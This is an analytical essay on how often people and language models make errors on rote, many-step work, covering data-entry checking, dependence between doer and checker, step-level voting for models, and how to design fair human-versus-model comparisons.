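Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to three methods of data entry, trained them, and had each enter 30 sheets of data. One group typed everything once, another typed it once and then checked the entries by eye, and the third used double entry, typing everything twice so that mismatches would reveal errors. The visual checkers left about 31 times as many errors as the double-entry group (2,958% more) and did not do significantly better than the group that didn't check.

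Because of the errors they missed, 66% of the visual checkers got a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a statistic that shows how consistently a set of questions measures the same thing. Some of those values were off by more than 0.40 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1.

Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues (2011) compared visual checking with double entry and with reading the data aloud in *Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking*. Visual checking left 14 times as many errors as double entry. The gap between 14 and 31 probably means little, because double entry leaves so few errors that a few more or fewer would change either ratio a lot.

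Double entry works better than checking by eye because nobody has to notice the error. A typist checking by eye has to spot one wrong digit among hundreds of right ones, and often doesn't look at all. Wiseman, Borghouts and colleagues, in *The Effect Of Interface Type On Visual Error Checking Behavior*, tracked the eyes of 22 people as each copied 180 numbers on a computer. On 75% of the numbers, people didn't look back at the screen between the last key press and confirming the entry. They compared the typed number with the original 21% of the time, and looked only at the typed number, presumably comparing it with their memory, 4% of the time. Full comparisons were less common when people also had to play Tetris (18%, against 27% without it). The 75% probably overstates how often people failed to check, because it includes anyone who checked only while typing.

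The same paper describes an earlier experiment in which people who were told to double-check the numbers they had entered caught 36% of their errors. In another version of the task, people entered an extra number that could be calculated from two of the others, just as the volume of a drug infusion can be calculated from its rate and time. The computer used this number as a *checksum* to test whether the values agreed, and this caught every error. A checksum is only possible when the data contain such a relationship, and it would miss two errors that cancelled each other out.

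A checker who catches 36% of errors raises the chance of an error-free eight-disc run from 77% to 85%, compared with 97% for the imaginary checker.

Checking also removes only some errors when the work involves judgement. *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis* (2024) reports a randomised trial in which 100 postgraduate students copied results out of published medical trials, the kind of data used in reviews that combine many studies. After a double-checking stage, the share of drug trials with at least one error in the extracted data fell from 64.65% to 44.88%. For trials of other treatments, it fell from 59.90% to 39.54%. The number of faulty records therefore fell by about a third. A record with three errors still counts as faulty after someone fixes two, but the results were similar when the researchers counted individual cells of the data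 tables.

### Errors of omission

It is harder to catch your own error when the error is a step you left out. Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, sorted the errors in incident reports from a US aviation safety database into slips, lapses and mistakes. Most were lapses or mistakes. Alexander suggests that there were few slips because pilots usually notice and correct them before anything worth reporting happens. Most lapses and mistakes ended only when air traffic control intervened.

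Pressing the wrong button usually has some unexpected effect, but forgetting to press one does not. Most of the lapses came to light by chance, during routine checks of the aircraft's settings or performance. People discovered errors of commission, such as pressing the wrong button, equally often through routine checks and by watching for the immediate result of an action. We can't tell from the reports what share of lapses pilots catch, because the database includes only incidents that somebody noticed and chose to report.

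Models often stop early or leave steps out. If a run is correct up to the point where it stops, a checker who compares each completed step with the instructions will find nothing wrong. Counting the steps would expose the error immediately.

### When the checker repeats the error

In the pooled clinical-trial figures, double entry only halves the error rate, from 0.29% of fields to 0.14%. If two typists made errors independently, both would get the same field wrong about eight times in a million, and often with different wrong values, which the comparison would catch. The observed rate is more than 160 times higher. Some of the gap may come from auditors' own errors or from differences between the trials that used each method, but two people can also easily misread bad handwriting in the same way.

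In the early nineteenth century, people known as computers calculated mathematical tables by hand, and the usual safeguard was to have two of them do the same calculation separately. In 1834 the Irish science writer Dionysius Lardner reported, in an article on Charles Babbage's calculating engine, that separate computers often made exactly the same error, so their agreement did not prove the answer was right. Lardner was promoting a machine that would replace them, so he had a reason to emphasize their errors.

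Safety engineers account for this by adjusting for dependence, which THERP divides into five levels. Let k be the probability that the checker fails if the two people are independent. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) gives the formulas for the probability that the checker fails when the doer already has. The table applies them to a doer and a checker who each have an error probability of 0.01.

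| Dependence | Chance that the checker fails too | With k = 0.01 | Both fail | Clean run of 255 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 97% |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 | 86% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 | 68% |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 0.505 | 0.005 | 27% |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 8% |

The fourth column is the third multiplied by 0.01, the chance that the doer makes the error. Checking cuts the error rate by a factor of 100 at zero dependence, by half at high dependence, and not at all at complete dependence. In the valve example from Kelly and Boring's course, a crew that missed one valve had a 0.5 chance of missing the next, which is roughly what the high-dependence formula gives.

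Each formula is a weighted average of k and 1. The weight on 1, called the degree of dependence, is 5% at the low level, about 14% at the moderate level and 50% at the high level. So at low dependence, a checker misses at least 5% of errors, however careful they are. Reducing k from 0.01 to 0.001 only lowers the share they miss from 6.0% to 5.1%. Once a checker is fairly good, making the check more independent helps much more than making the checker more careful.

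By this measure, the pooled data-entry figures look like high dependence, since the error rate after double entry (0.14%) is 48% of the rate after single entry (0.29%). This comparison is only suggestive because the two rates come from different sets of trials.

The 0.01 failure rate for the checker is also optimistic. Swain and Guttmann have a separate table for how often checkers fail to detect errors, and the people who checked their own work missed 64% of their errors. We can't tell how much of that was due to dependence between doing the task and checking it.

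Yang and Park point out that the 5%, 14% and 50% never had a documented basis. The handbook itself recommended revising them when data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years. To estimate the degree of dependence from data, Yang and Park use

a = (m − wk) / (w(1 − k)),

where w is the number of people who failed at one action and m is the number of those who also failed at the next. They used records of student operators starting up a simulated reactor and took k to be 0.001, SPAR-H's nominal value. For one pair of actions, five of 15 students failed at the first, and one of those five failed at the second. That gives (1 − 0.005)/(5 × 0.999), or about 20%.

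Across the eight pairs listed, the estimates run from 20% to 100%. They are very rough because each pair has only one or two joint failures. One failure out of five, for example, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. The list includes no pairs without a joint failure. If such pairs were left out, dependence would look stronger than it is. The data also describe one person doing two actions in a row rather than one person checking another.

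Yang and Park's preliminary analysis found less dependence between two actions when they involved different parts of the display, types of task or types of error. If that holds for checkers, the best check would differ from the original work as much as possible. The NRC's current guidance relies less on fixed levels of dependence. Analysts decide whether two failures are independent, completely dependent or in between. For those in between, they can use a quick screening value or work out how the first failure changes the conditions for the second action.

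### Do models notice their own errors?

Reasoning models sometimes correct a step in their working, but the evidence so far suggests that models rarely recover once an error is in the answer. In the arithmetic test by Panda's team, accepting later correct answers barely improved scores, and agents in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* seldom recovered. Neither result counts errors that models fix in their working.

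In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested models on Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, with a winning strategy in the prompt. Their Checker Jumping strategy is closer to a rote procedure than Apple's search algorithm, because it tells the model how to pick a good move based on the checkers around the empty space. At each step the model had to write the move and the new board position.

In one test, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to write eight moves in a row from a given position, with 15 checkers of each colour. From the hardest position, it got the first move right 50% of the time, and its accuracy on each of the next seven moves was also 50%. From the position just before that one, accuracy was 74% on the first move and 73% on the eighth. GPT-5.2 was evidently very good at continuing from a correct position, but it showed no sign of repairing a wrong one.

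The usual way to reduce errors on long tasks is to split them up. Pushkin and Abbé compared asking for the whole solution at once, restarting whenever the model stopped on its own, and using a separate model call for every step. Separate calls generally worked best, since earlier text can't confuse a model that never receives it, though GPT-5.2 sometimes did better with restarts. But separate calls also remove any chance of recovery. Each call receives only the current position, so if one call leaves out a checker when it writes out the board, the next has no earlier board to compare it with, an error that a person moving real checkers can't make.

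### Voting on every step

Another way to check a model is to ask it the same question several times and take a vote, which is the equivalent of double entry. A common rule is to keep asking until one answer is ahead by a set margin. Suppose the model is right with probability p, always gives the same wrong answer otherwise, and makes its errors independently. With a margin of k votes (a different k from THERP's), the right answer wins with probability

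1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

At an error rate of one in 1,000, a margin of three leaves a wrong result about once in a billion steps.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this rule to solve Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. Without voting, an error rate of one in 1,000 would leave almost no chance of a perfect run. By the formula, a margin of two would raise the chance to about 35% and a margin of three to about 99.9%. The team used three, and every move was correct. The votes were independent enough for several reasons. Each call received only the strategy, the current position and the previous move, so no earlier error or clutter could affect all the votes together. The steps were all similarly difficult. The system also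 discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because the reasoning in such answers had often gone wrong. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, against roughly one in 1,000 for shorter ones, and discarding answers by these two rules reduced the number of steps at which the first two votes were both wrong. Even so, one step needed 18 rounds of voting for no apparent reason.

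Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tried the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and no step went wrong both times. This is limited evidence that the errors are independent, because at one error in 1,000, each attempt would contain only about ten errors. If none of ten errors repeats, the true repeat rate could still be as high as about 26% (at 95% confidence). The test therefore rules out something like THERP's high dependence but not its low or moderate levels. The full run is better evidence, since strong dependence would almost certainly have produced a wrong move somewhere in its million steps.

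The formula also shows that voting increases errors on steps the model usually gets wrong. If the model is right only 40% of the time on a step, a margin of three votes lowers its chance of being right to 23%, and a margin of ten lowers it to under 2%.

### Hard steps

In Tower of Hanoi, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on any step in puzzles of up to 12 discs, which voting can handle. In Checker Jumping, it was almost always right on most steps, but with 12 or more checkers of each colour it was wrong more than half the time on a few. Pushkin and Abbé call these *hard steps*. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 completed the whole puzzle when it worked one step at a time, in 50 runs at each size.

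| Checkers of each colour | Moves | One answer per step | Voting, margin of three | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

Voting succeeded every time with 224 moves, never with 255, and 96% of the time with 288, so length alone can't explain the results. Success depends on whether the puzzle contains a step the model usually gets wrong. In a 255-move puzzle, a single step that always goes wrong adds only 0.4 percentage points to the average error rate but reduces whole-run success to zero.

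Repeated samples from one model can be almost identical at hard steps. When Pushkin and Abbé asked GPT-5.2 for one of its hardest moves 100 times, they got only two answers, 78 of one and 22 of the other. GPT-5.2 usually erred by adding a blue checker to a long row of blue ones, and o4-mini by leaving out a red checker from a long row of red ones. Both models tended to choose the right move but write the resulting board wrongly, whereas their errors in Tower of Hanoi were mainly wrong moves. The checker errors resemble the failure to copy a long string of identical characters. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering every checker might prevent them, but they did not test this.

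The paper's remedy, LEAD, changes the context in which the model answers. When a batch of one-step answers disagrees, the system prompts the model to write the next eight moves from the current position and also from the one before it. It discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made, then takes a vote among the remaining sequences on the current move. On the step where GPT-5.2 had 50% accuracy, starting one move earlier raised accuracy to 74%, and starting two moves earlier raised it to 100%. The model could evidently make that move, but only reliably when it started from an earlier position.

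LEAD never goes back, so once it accepts a wrong move, it checks later sequences against that move. It can also miss an error when the initial answers all agree on it. With 17 checkers, GPT-5.2's initial answers agreed on errors so often that Pushkin and Abbé had to sample 70 answers per step instead of 17. LEAD also uses many more tokens than simpler methods. For o4-mini with 13 checkers, it used about 7 million per solution, roughly 15 times as many as a single answer per step and almost five times as many as simple voting.

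### Do different models make the same errors?

Pushkin and Abbé also compared where different models made errors on Checker Jumping with 13 checkers of each colour. They used the *total variation distance*, the share of one model's errors that would have to move to other steps to match the distribution of another's. It is 0 if two models distribute their errors identically across steps and 1 if they never make errors on the same step. The distance between different models was much larger than between repeated samples of the same model, so the hard steps were mostly specific to each model.

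This suggests that a vote among several models could succeed where a vote among copies of one fails, but Pushkin and Abbé did not test this, and their evidence comes from one puzzle. Different models may share more errors when the cause is a pattern learned from similar training text. In the riddle experiment by Fascendini's team, for example, most of the models' errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick that was no longer there. If the models tend to fail on the same riddles, a vote would often choose the trick answer, but the published averages don't show whether they do.

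### People checking models, and models checking people

If people and models make different errors, each could catch the other's. Radpour (2026) makes this argument in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, in reply to a test of how well models recognise laboratory hazards. The test's developers had concluded that models were unsafe to deploy because none identified more than 70% of the hazards. Radpour objects that a model can be useful as a second check even if it isn't good enough to work alone, because it doesn't get tired or come to accept bad practice after months of routine work.

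Radpour gives the example of a person who notices 80% of hazards and a model that notices 70%. The person misses 20% and the model 30%, so both miss 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. If the person is tired and notices only half, adding the model reduces the share of missed hazards from 50% to 15%. Multiplying the two rates assumes that the errors are independent, and Radpour doesn't measure whether they are. Radpour does say that the benefit requires weakly correlated errors, and regards a person uncritically accepting the model's wrong answers as the most dangerous case.

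Adding the model still helps when its misses partly depend on the person's. With the model's 30% miss rate in THERP's formulas, both would miss 6.7% of hazards at low dependence, 8% at moderate and 13% at high, compared with 20% for the person alone. The model adds nothing only at complete dependence, assuming the person pays as much attention as before. If the person relaxes because a model is also checking, the pair could do worse than the person alone.

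The argument needs more care when applied to routine clerical work, where errors are much rarer. Suppose a clerk gets three fields in 1,000 wrong, and a model checks them all. If the model catches all three errors but also flags 1% of the correct fields, it will raise about ten false alarms. Radpour treats false alarms as a minor inconvenience, which is reasonable when a missed error could cause an explosion. But a clerk who finds that most alarms are false may start dismissing them without looking.

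Radpour cites a clinical study in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. This shows that the combination helped, but not whether the model was wrong on the same cases as the doctors. The earlier evidence from individual tasks is mixed on whether people and models make the same errors. People did better than models on the altered riddles and worse on the originals, which suggests different errors. But typists and models can both lose their place where a text repeats itself, and an illegible form is a problem for both.

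Measuring how often models repeat clerks' errors would be fairly simple. An auditor could take 100 fields that clerks entered wrongly, give the same forms to a model, and count how many it also got wrong. A model with an error rate of 0.3% should get none or one wrong at zero dependence, about five at low dependence and about 50 at high dependence. At the usual single-entry error rate, finding 100 errors would take about 35,000 fields, far fewer than the million or more values that each of the West African research sites had already entered twice. The model would have to work from the original forms without seeing the clerks' entries, because otherwise it would be reviewing their work rather than repeating it.

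## What error rate would a model need to match a person?

The error rate a model would need depends on which person it is compared with, so anyone who claims that a model matches human performance has to specify the comparison. To match a clerk who types each form once, a model copying fields could get no more than about three in 1,000 wrong. To match two clerks who type the form separately and then resolve any differences, it could get no more than about one in 700 wrong. To match someone working through a procedure from memory, it could get perhaps one step in 50 wrong.

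### Three human baselines

The table uses the rates from safety engineering and clerical audits. The unaided person works from memory. Panko's range for simple mental work is 1% to 5%, and THERP gives a 5% omission rate for someone who has a procedure but doesn't use it, so 2% is a round middle figure. The careful person keeps the written procedure in view and marks off each item, and the checked process is double entry.

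| Baseline | Typical per-step error rate | Plausible range | Run length at which half of runs fail | Chance of 255 clean steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided person | 2% | 1% to 5% | 34 steps (14 to 69) | 0.6% |
| Careful person with a written procedure | 0.3% | 0.1% to 1% | 231 steps (69 to 693) | 46% |
| Checked process | 0.14% | 0.016% to 0.15% | 495 steps (460 to 4,400) | 70% |

The range for the checked process comes from applying THERP's formulas for low and high dependence to an error rate of 0.3%. The typical figure is near the worse end of that range because the pooled double-entry studies show little benefit from the second typist. Marcus would reject all three rows because he thinks a computer is the right standard.

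Error rates in real workplaces vary even more than the table suggests. In *Digitization of Historical Data from Somalia's Last Smallpox Outbreaks 1976-1977*, researchers copying old case lists got about 1.6% of entries wrong on the first pass. After double entry, 1.01% were still wrong, about seven times the pooled double-entry rate. *Comparison of precision of a paperless electronic input method* reports seven wrong entries in 13,478 (0.05%) on a fertility laboratory's paper forms. Half of all runs would contain an error within about 43 fields at the smallpox team's first-pass rate, and within about 1,300 at the laboratory's. A developer could therefore make the same model look better or worse than people by choosing which group to use as the baseline.

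### Copying 1,000 fields

At the pooled single-entry rate of 0.29% per field, a clerk copying 1,000 fields makes 2.9 errors on average and has about a 5.5% chance (0.9971^1000) of making none. At the double-entry rate of 0.14%, the chance of making none is about 25%.

If a model's errors are scattered at random, it needs a per-field error rate of 1 − A^(1/1000) to complete a 1,000-field run without error with probability A. The table adds two stricter targets that neither process reaches.

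| Target for 1,000 fields | Chance of a flawless run | Errors per run | Per-field error rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match single entry | 5.5% | 2.9 | 0.29% (1 in 345) |
| Match double entry | 25% | 1.4 | 0.14% (1 in 714) |
| Flawless half the time | 50% | 0.7 | 0.069% (1 in 1,443) |
| Flawless nine times in ten | 90% | 0.1 | 0.0105% (1 in 9,500) |

These are rates per field. If a model writes each field as five tokens, matching single entry allows about one wrong token in 1,700.

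When human errors cluster, the target rate depends on whether the model must match people's total errors or their share of error-free records. The typists at Dangassa in West Africa, for example, disagreed on 1.54% of values but had no disagreements in 56% of their records, which held about 1,000 values each. A model with randomly scattered errors would match the total at an error rate of 1.54%, but it would need a rate of about 0.058%, roughly 27 times lower, to produce as many error-free records.

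The right target depends on how people use the data. If one wrong field spoils a record, as in a payment file, the share of clean records matters. If researchers average the values over thousands of patients, the total number of errors matters more. A pooled error rate for people and an average rate for a model aren't enough to compare people and the model on both measures, because neither rate shows how the errors are spread across runs.

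### People and models on the same clerical task

Few studies measure error rates for both people and models, and most of those that do are in medicine. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) is the best-designed comparison. It took place within six ongoing systematic reviews, which are studies that combine the published trials on a question. In one arm, people extracted the trial data in the usual way. In the other, one of three versions of Claude extracted the data and a person verified it. Adjudicators who did not know which method had produced an entry judged 9,341 data elements from 63 studies.

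The model-assisted arm got 9.0% of elements wrong and the human-only arm 11.0%. Missed items were the most common error in both, and the assisted method saved a median of 41 minutes per study. But the 9.0% is the error rate of a model and a person working together, so it doesn't show how often the model alone was wrong. The published range of 8.4% to 9.6% is also probably too narrow. It matches a calculation that treats all 9,341 elements as independent, although they came from only 63 studies and one confusing trial report could cause several errors.

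The preprint *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* tests a system, otto-SR, without a human verifier. On 4,495 data points from 495 studies, otto-SR got 6.9% wrong and graduate-level researchers got 20.3% wrong. The reference answers came from a blinded adjudication of the data in the original reviews. The gap is large, but the team that built otto-SR also ran the comparison. The system's announcement page, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, describes the human side as "traditional dual human workflows", which suggests a stronger baseline than a researcher working alone.

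People's error rates in these two studies differ by almost a factor of two on nominally the same job. A model that got 15% of entries wrong would be less accurate than the people in Gartlehner's study and more accurate than those in the otto-SR study. Both studies' human error rates, like those for record abstraction, are far higher than the rate for typing a form.

Copying from paper forms is closer to rote work. Tuti, Okech and colleagues (2026), in *Using a novel hybrid AI-based paper-to-digital pipeline*, used an image-recognition model, not a language model, to read redesigned admission and discharge forms from eight Kenyan hospitals. It read 95.66% of handwritten text fields exactly right, and the new process cut the number of forms needing correction by 60%. The team took as correct the entries that hospital staff had typed and then checked against the scanned form, so the study gives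 no human error rate to compare with the model's 4.3%. They also rejected 29% of the scans as too poor to use. Most of these were carbon copies that people could barely read either, but a clerk would still have had to deal with them.

Medical coding has no human and model error rates measured on the same cases. Chen, Hsu and Chen (2026), in *Revenue-sensitive evaluation of AI-assisted ICD-10-CM coding and human-AI collaboration*, cite human error rates of 3% to 30% from earlier work but did not test human coders on the same cases. Their best model, a specialised one trained on hospital records, found 57% of the correct codes. Three open language models without such training scored close to zero on 200 admissions, but this is weak evidence of how leading models would perform.

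| Task | Errors with a model | Errors by people | Source of the reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial data (Gartlehner and colleagues) | 9.0%, after a person verified the output | 11.0% | Blinded adjudicators |
| Trial data (*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*) | 6.9% | 20.3% | Blinded adjudication of earlier reviews |
| Handwritten text on hospital forms (Tuti and colleagues) | 4.3% | Not measured | Staff entries checked against the scan |
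| Diagnosis codes (Chen and colleagues) | 43% of codes missed | 3% to 30%, from other studies | Codes in US hospital records |

Even when total error rates are available for both a model and people, they can hide differences in the kinds of errors each makes. In *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation*, a study of breast cancer records, the model captured 41 survival events and manual review captured 11. But the model left the cancer stage missing in 12.2% of cases, compared with 3.1% for manual review. The paper suggests that reviewers working through many charts become mechanical and overlook deaths mentioned in scattered places. That would fit the research on boredom, but the study did not test this explanation.

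### Who decides the right answer?

When people write the reference answers, any mistakes in those answers go uncounted. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, two medical students separately extracted data from eight studies and resolved their differences, and a resident verified the result. The team then scored GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro against that version, so a correct model answer counted as an error wherever all three people were wrong.

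This happens often enough to matter:

- In *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes*, 35 answers that first counted as the model's false alarms turned out to be human errors.
- In *Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring*, model and human scores for patients' other illnesses differed in about a quarter of records. In roughly a third of those, the model had found illnesses that the human consensus missed or misclassified. That puts the consensus wrong in about one record in 12, before counting any errors that both made.
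- In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, about 7.5% of the routine data serving as the reference did not match the values found on review. The model disagreed with specific values in 8.6% of test cases, so errors in the reference could account for much of its apparent error rate.

Using two reviewers and an adjudicator reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Core open science practices in major medical journals* used that method to record whether papers shared their data, but after an audit the team still corrected roughly a third of the data-sharing labels examined. The reviewers had mostly disagreed about what counted as sharing rather than missed information. Tests written for models have the same problem. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of 50 airline customer-service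 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

Judgement tasks may have no single right answer. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) gives the example of a remark that a test labels "unsupportive" although most people rated it as at least somewhat supportive. Rote work is easier to score because a tester can know the correct answers before anyone starts copying. The tester can have people write a list of known values onto blank forms, then check the forms against the list before giving the forms to the clerks and the model.

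### What a fair comparison needs

Published guidance mostly concerns what testers should disclose. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, asks for the number of human participants, how they were recruited, their working conditions, and any differences between the human test and the model's. If the human and model scores use different statistics, the testers should justify the difference. If they have no human baseline, they should explain why and offer another reference point. These disclosures help readers judge whether a comparison is fair, but they don't ensure that it is.

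The time limit can determine whether a model or a person does better. *PaperBench* (2025) tested whether models could reproduce machine-learning research. It also recruited eight people who held or were studying for a PhD in the field, and gave them instructions as close as possible to the models'. OpenAI's o1 was ahead early on, but the people overtook it after 24 hours of work. In copying, the model would probably do better under a tight limit but worse under a generous one, because the person could use the extra time to check their work.

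Access to tools matters just as much. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), people could use AI tools on one set of tasks, and METR warns that this may have inflated their scores. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) deliberately let its two human participants per task use a coding assistant running Claude Opus 4.8, and they could question the same simulated customer as the model. The agent also ran on Opus 4.8, and it did worse than the stronger human attempt on most tasks. This is a sensible baseline for measuring what a person adds to the model, but it can't show how well either does alone. If a clerk's software rejects impossible dates, a model compared with that clerk should have the same software.

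Incentives and instructions affect how people trade speed for accuracy. METR told people to reach a threshold on one set of tasks and to get the highest score they could in eight hours on another. Students who volunteer for a typing experiment have less reason to look back at the form than clerks who know an auditor will check their work.

Training may matter most. When the fertility laboratory introduced its electronic system, staff made 11 errors in 6,432 entries (0.17%) during the learning period and one error in 18,752 entries (about 0.005%) afterwards, although a single error gives only a rough idea of the later rate. Comparing a model with staff who were still learning the system would have meant using a human error rate about 30 times higher than the one they later reached.

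*On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* draws on the distinction between *performance*, what someone does on a particular test, and *competence*, what they are able to do. A model that copies every value correctly but prints it in the wrong format has performed badly, but this doesn't show that it can't copy. If people can practise with the form before the test, the model should also get a prompt that someone has tried out and corrected on separate examples.

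For the 1,000-field case, a fair test would give the model and the clerks the same scans, written instructions and automatic checks. The clerks would have at least six months' experience, the point after which Swain and Guttmann saw little improvement, and would work at their normal pace for their normal pay. The same program would score the final entries of both. The tester would publish each clerk's error rate as well as the average, because the average may not describe any actual clerk.

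### How many fields to test

If a model copies n fields without an error, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n. With independent errors at rate p, the chance of copying all n fields correctly is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p ≈ 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Claim about the true error rate | Error-free fields needed |
|---|---|
| Below 1% | 300 |
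| Below 0.29% (single entry) | 1,030 |
| Below 0.14% (double entry) | 2,140 |
| Below 0.1% | 3,000 |
| Below 0.01% | 30,000 |

These are minimums, and a good model can easily fail such a test. A model with a true error rate of 0.07%, half that of double entry, would average 1.5 errors in 2,140 fields and have only about a 22% chance of making none. One error raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. A test would need about 14,000 fields to have an 80% chance of showing that this model's rate is below 0.14%.

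Those figures apply when the human rate is already known. If the tester also has to measure it, they need roughly 16,000 fields from people and another 16,000 from the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 0.29% and half that rate at the usual 5% significance level. At five to ten seconds a field, the people would spend about 22 to 44 hours typing in total.

Steps within one run aren't independent, so they carry less information than the same number of separate trials. Survey statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items in each group and ρ is how strongly errors within a group are correlated. With 1,000 fields per run, even a ρ of 0.01 makes the divisor about 11. Three runs of 1,000 fields give about as much information as 270 independent fields, so finding no errors in them shows only that the rate is below about 1.1%.

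Counting whole runs avoids this problem, but it measures how often a run contains an error, not the error rate per field. If a model completes 30 runs of 1,000 fields without an error, the tester can be 95% confident that no more than 9.5% of runs would contain one, assuming only that the runs are independent. The per-field rate could still exceed the 0.01% limit that 3/30,000 would suggest. If the bad runs had 35 errors each, like the bad records at Dangassa, the average rate could be as high as 0.33%, slightly worse than single entry.

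In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues build on software engineers' definition of reliability as the probability of no failures over a given number of future tasks, under stated conditions of use. Their method assumes that tasks are independent, which they consider reasonable when each task starts in a fresh session. They say it doesn't apply to long contexts or to agents, where one outcome depends on the last. Starting a new session for each form would therefore make a test of form copying easier to interpret, and might also improve accuracy.

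They also require the test inputs to match the *operational profile*, the mix of inputs that the system will receive in use. If one form in ten is a faint carbon copy, one test form in ten should be too. Testing a model on 30,000 clean, typed forms doesn't measure its error rate on carbon copies, even if it makes no errors.

### Is an equal average enough?

Two processes with the same error rate can do very different amounts of damage. In Gartlehner's study, the model-assisted arm made fewer errors overall, but its rate of major errors was 2.5%, against 2.7% for people, which is too small a difference to tell them apart. A review team that cared only about serious errors would have saved time by using the model but seen no clear gain in accuracy.

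Medical coding shows how widely the stakes can vary. Many health systems pay a hospital a fixed amount for each admission, based on its diagnosis codes. Chen and colleagues gave each code a weight based on the payments for the admissions in which it appears. The median weight was 2.14 and the highest was 28.17. These weights don't measure the cost of a single error. When the team removed individual codes from patients' records, the payment category ever changed for only 6 of the 20 codes they tested.

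Errors also differ in how easy they are to catch. A missing cancer stage leaves a visible blank, but an overlooked death leaves the patient recorded as alive. Suppose a clerk gets 0.29% of fields wrong and routine checks catch half of those errors, because a slipped finger often produces an impossible value. A model might make half as many errors, but if its wrong values look plausible, the same checks, which were developed around human errors, might catch only one in ten. The clerk's process would leave 0.145% of fields wrong and the model's about 0.13%. At these illustrative catch rates, halving the error rate would barely improve the data.

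A model's probabilities can be accurate on average without helping a reviewer find the most costly errors. In a simulation, Chen and colleagues sent 20% of admissions to a perfect human reviewer. The model's probabilities were accurate on average, but choosing the admissions it was least sure of reduced the financial risk by 19.7%, about the same as choosing at random (20.0%). Choosing by the estimated money at stake reduced it by 43.2%.

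Rabanser and colleagues offer the fullest attempt to measure such differences apart from accuracy. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the customer-service tasks and on a set of 165 research and file-handling tasks called GAIA. They borrowed four properties from aviation, nuclear power and similar industries:

- *consistency*, whether the model does the same thing when it repeats a task
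- *robustness*, whether it copes with tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions
- *predictability*, whether its stated confidence matches its results
- *safety*, how often it breaks rules and how much harm that does

One way to measure consistency is to run each task five times, work out the model's success rate p on that task, and average (2p − 1)² over all tasks. A model that always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1. A model that succeeds in three of five runs on every task scores (0.2)² = 0.04. Both are 60% accurate, but a manager could give the first model the tasks it can do and give people the others.

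Repeated runs can also show whether a model's failures are scattered evenly or concentrated in certain tasks. The essay *AI's Reliability Gap* lists scores for one attempt and for succeeding on every one of several attempts. On a test of tax work, the leading model scored about 78% on one attempt and about 29% on five out of five. Since 0.78^5 is also about 29%, its failures look scattered evenly over the tasks, unless someone calculated the 29% from the 78%. On a banking test, the leading model scored about 37% on one attempt and about 21% on four out of four, where evenly scattered failures would give about 2%. The banking model is much less accurate, but it is easier to predict which tasks it will get right.

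Rabanser's combined score for consistency, robustness and predictability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, and hardly at all on GAIA. Models handled outright tool failures well but often did worse when someone rephrased the instructions. Their confidence came closer to their average success rate, but on GAIA it became no more useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The newest models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

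This evidence is weaker for rote work than for agents in general. The tasks require planning, each benchmark used a single software set-up, and another language model judged the rule violations. Rabanser and colleagues also tested no people, and a clerk may well enter the same smudged digit differently from one day to the next, so the results can't show that models are less consistent than the people they might replace.

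Consistency has a disadvantage when many organisations use the same model. A hundred clerks at a hundred hospitals make different errors, which partly cancel when researchers pool the data, but one model could make the same error at all hundred. Suppose a form has 345 fields and the model always misreads the same one. Its average error rate is 0.29%, the same as a typist's, but one variable is wrong for every patient in the country. In *Large Language Models can extract morphological data from taxonomic descriptions*, ChatGPT filled in 5,559 table cells from descriptions of plants and made 200 errors. Its error rate was 13.6% for one group of flower-head features, mostly because it confused individual leaf-like bracts with the whole ring of them, and between 2.1% and 5.4% for the other five groups.

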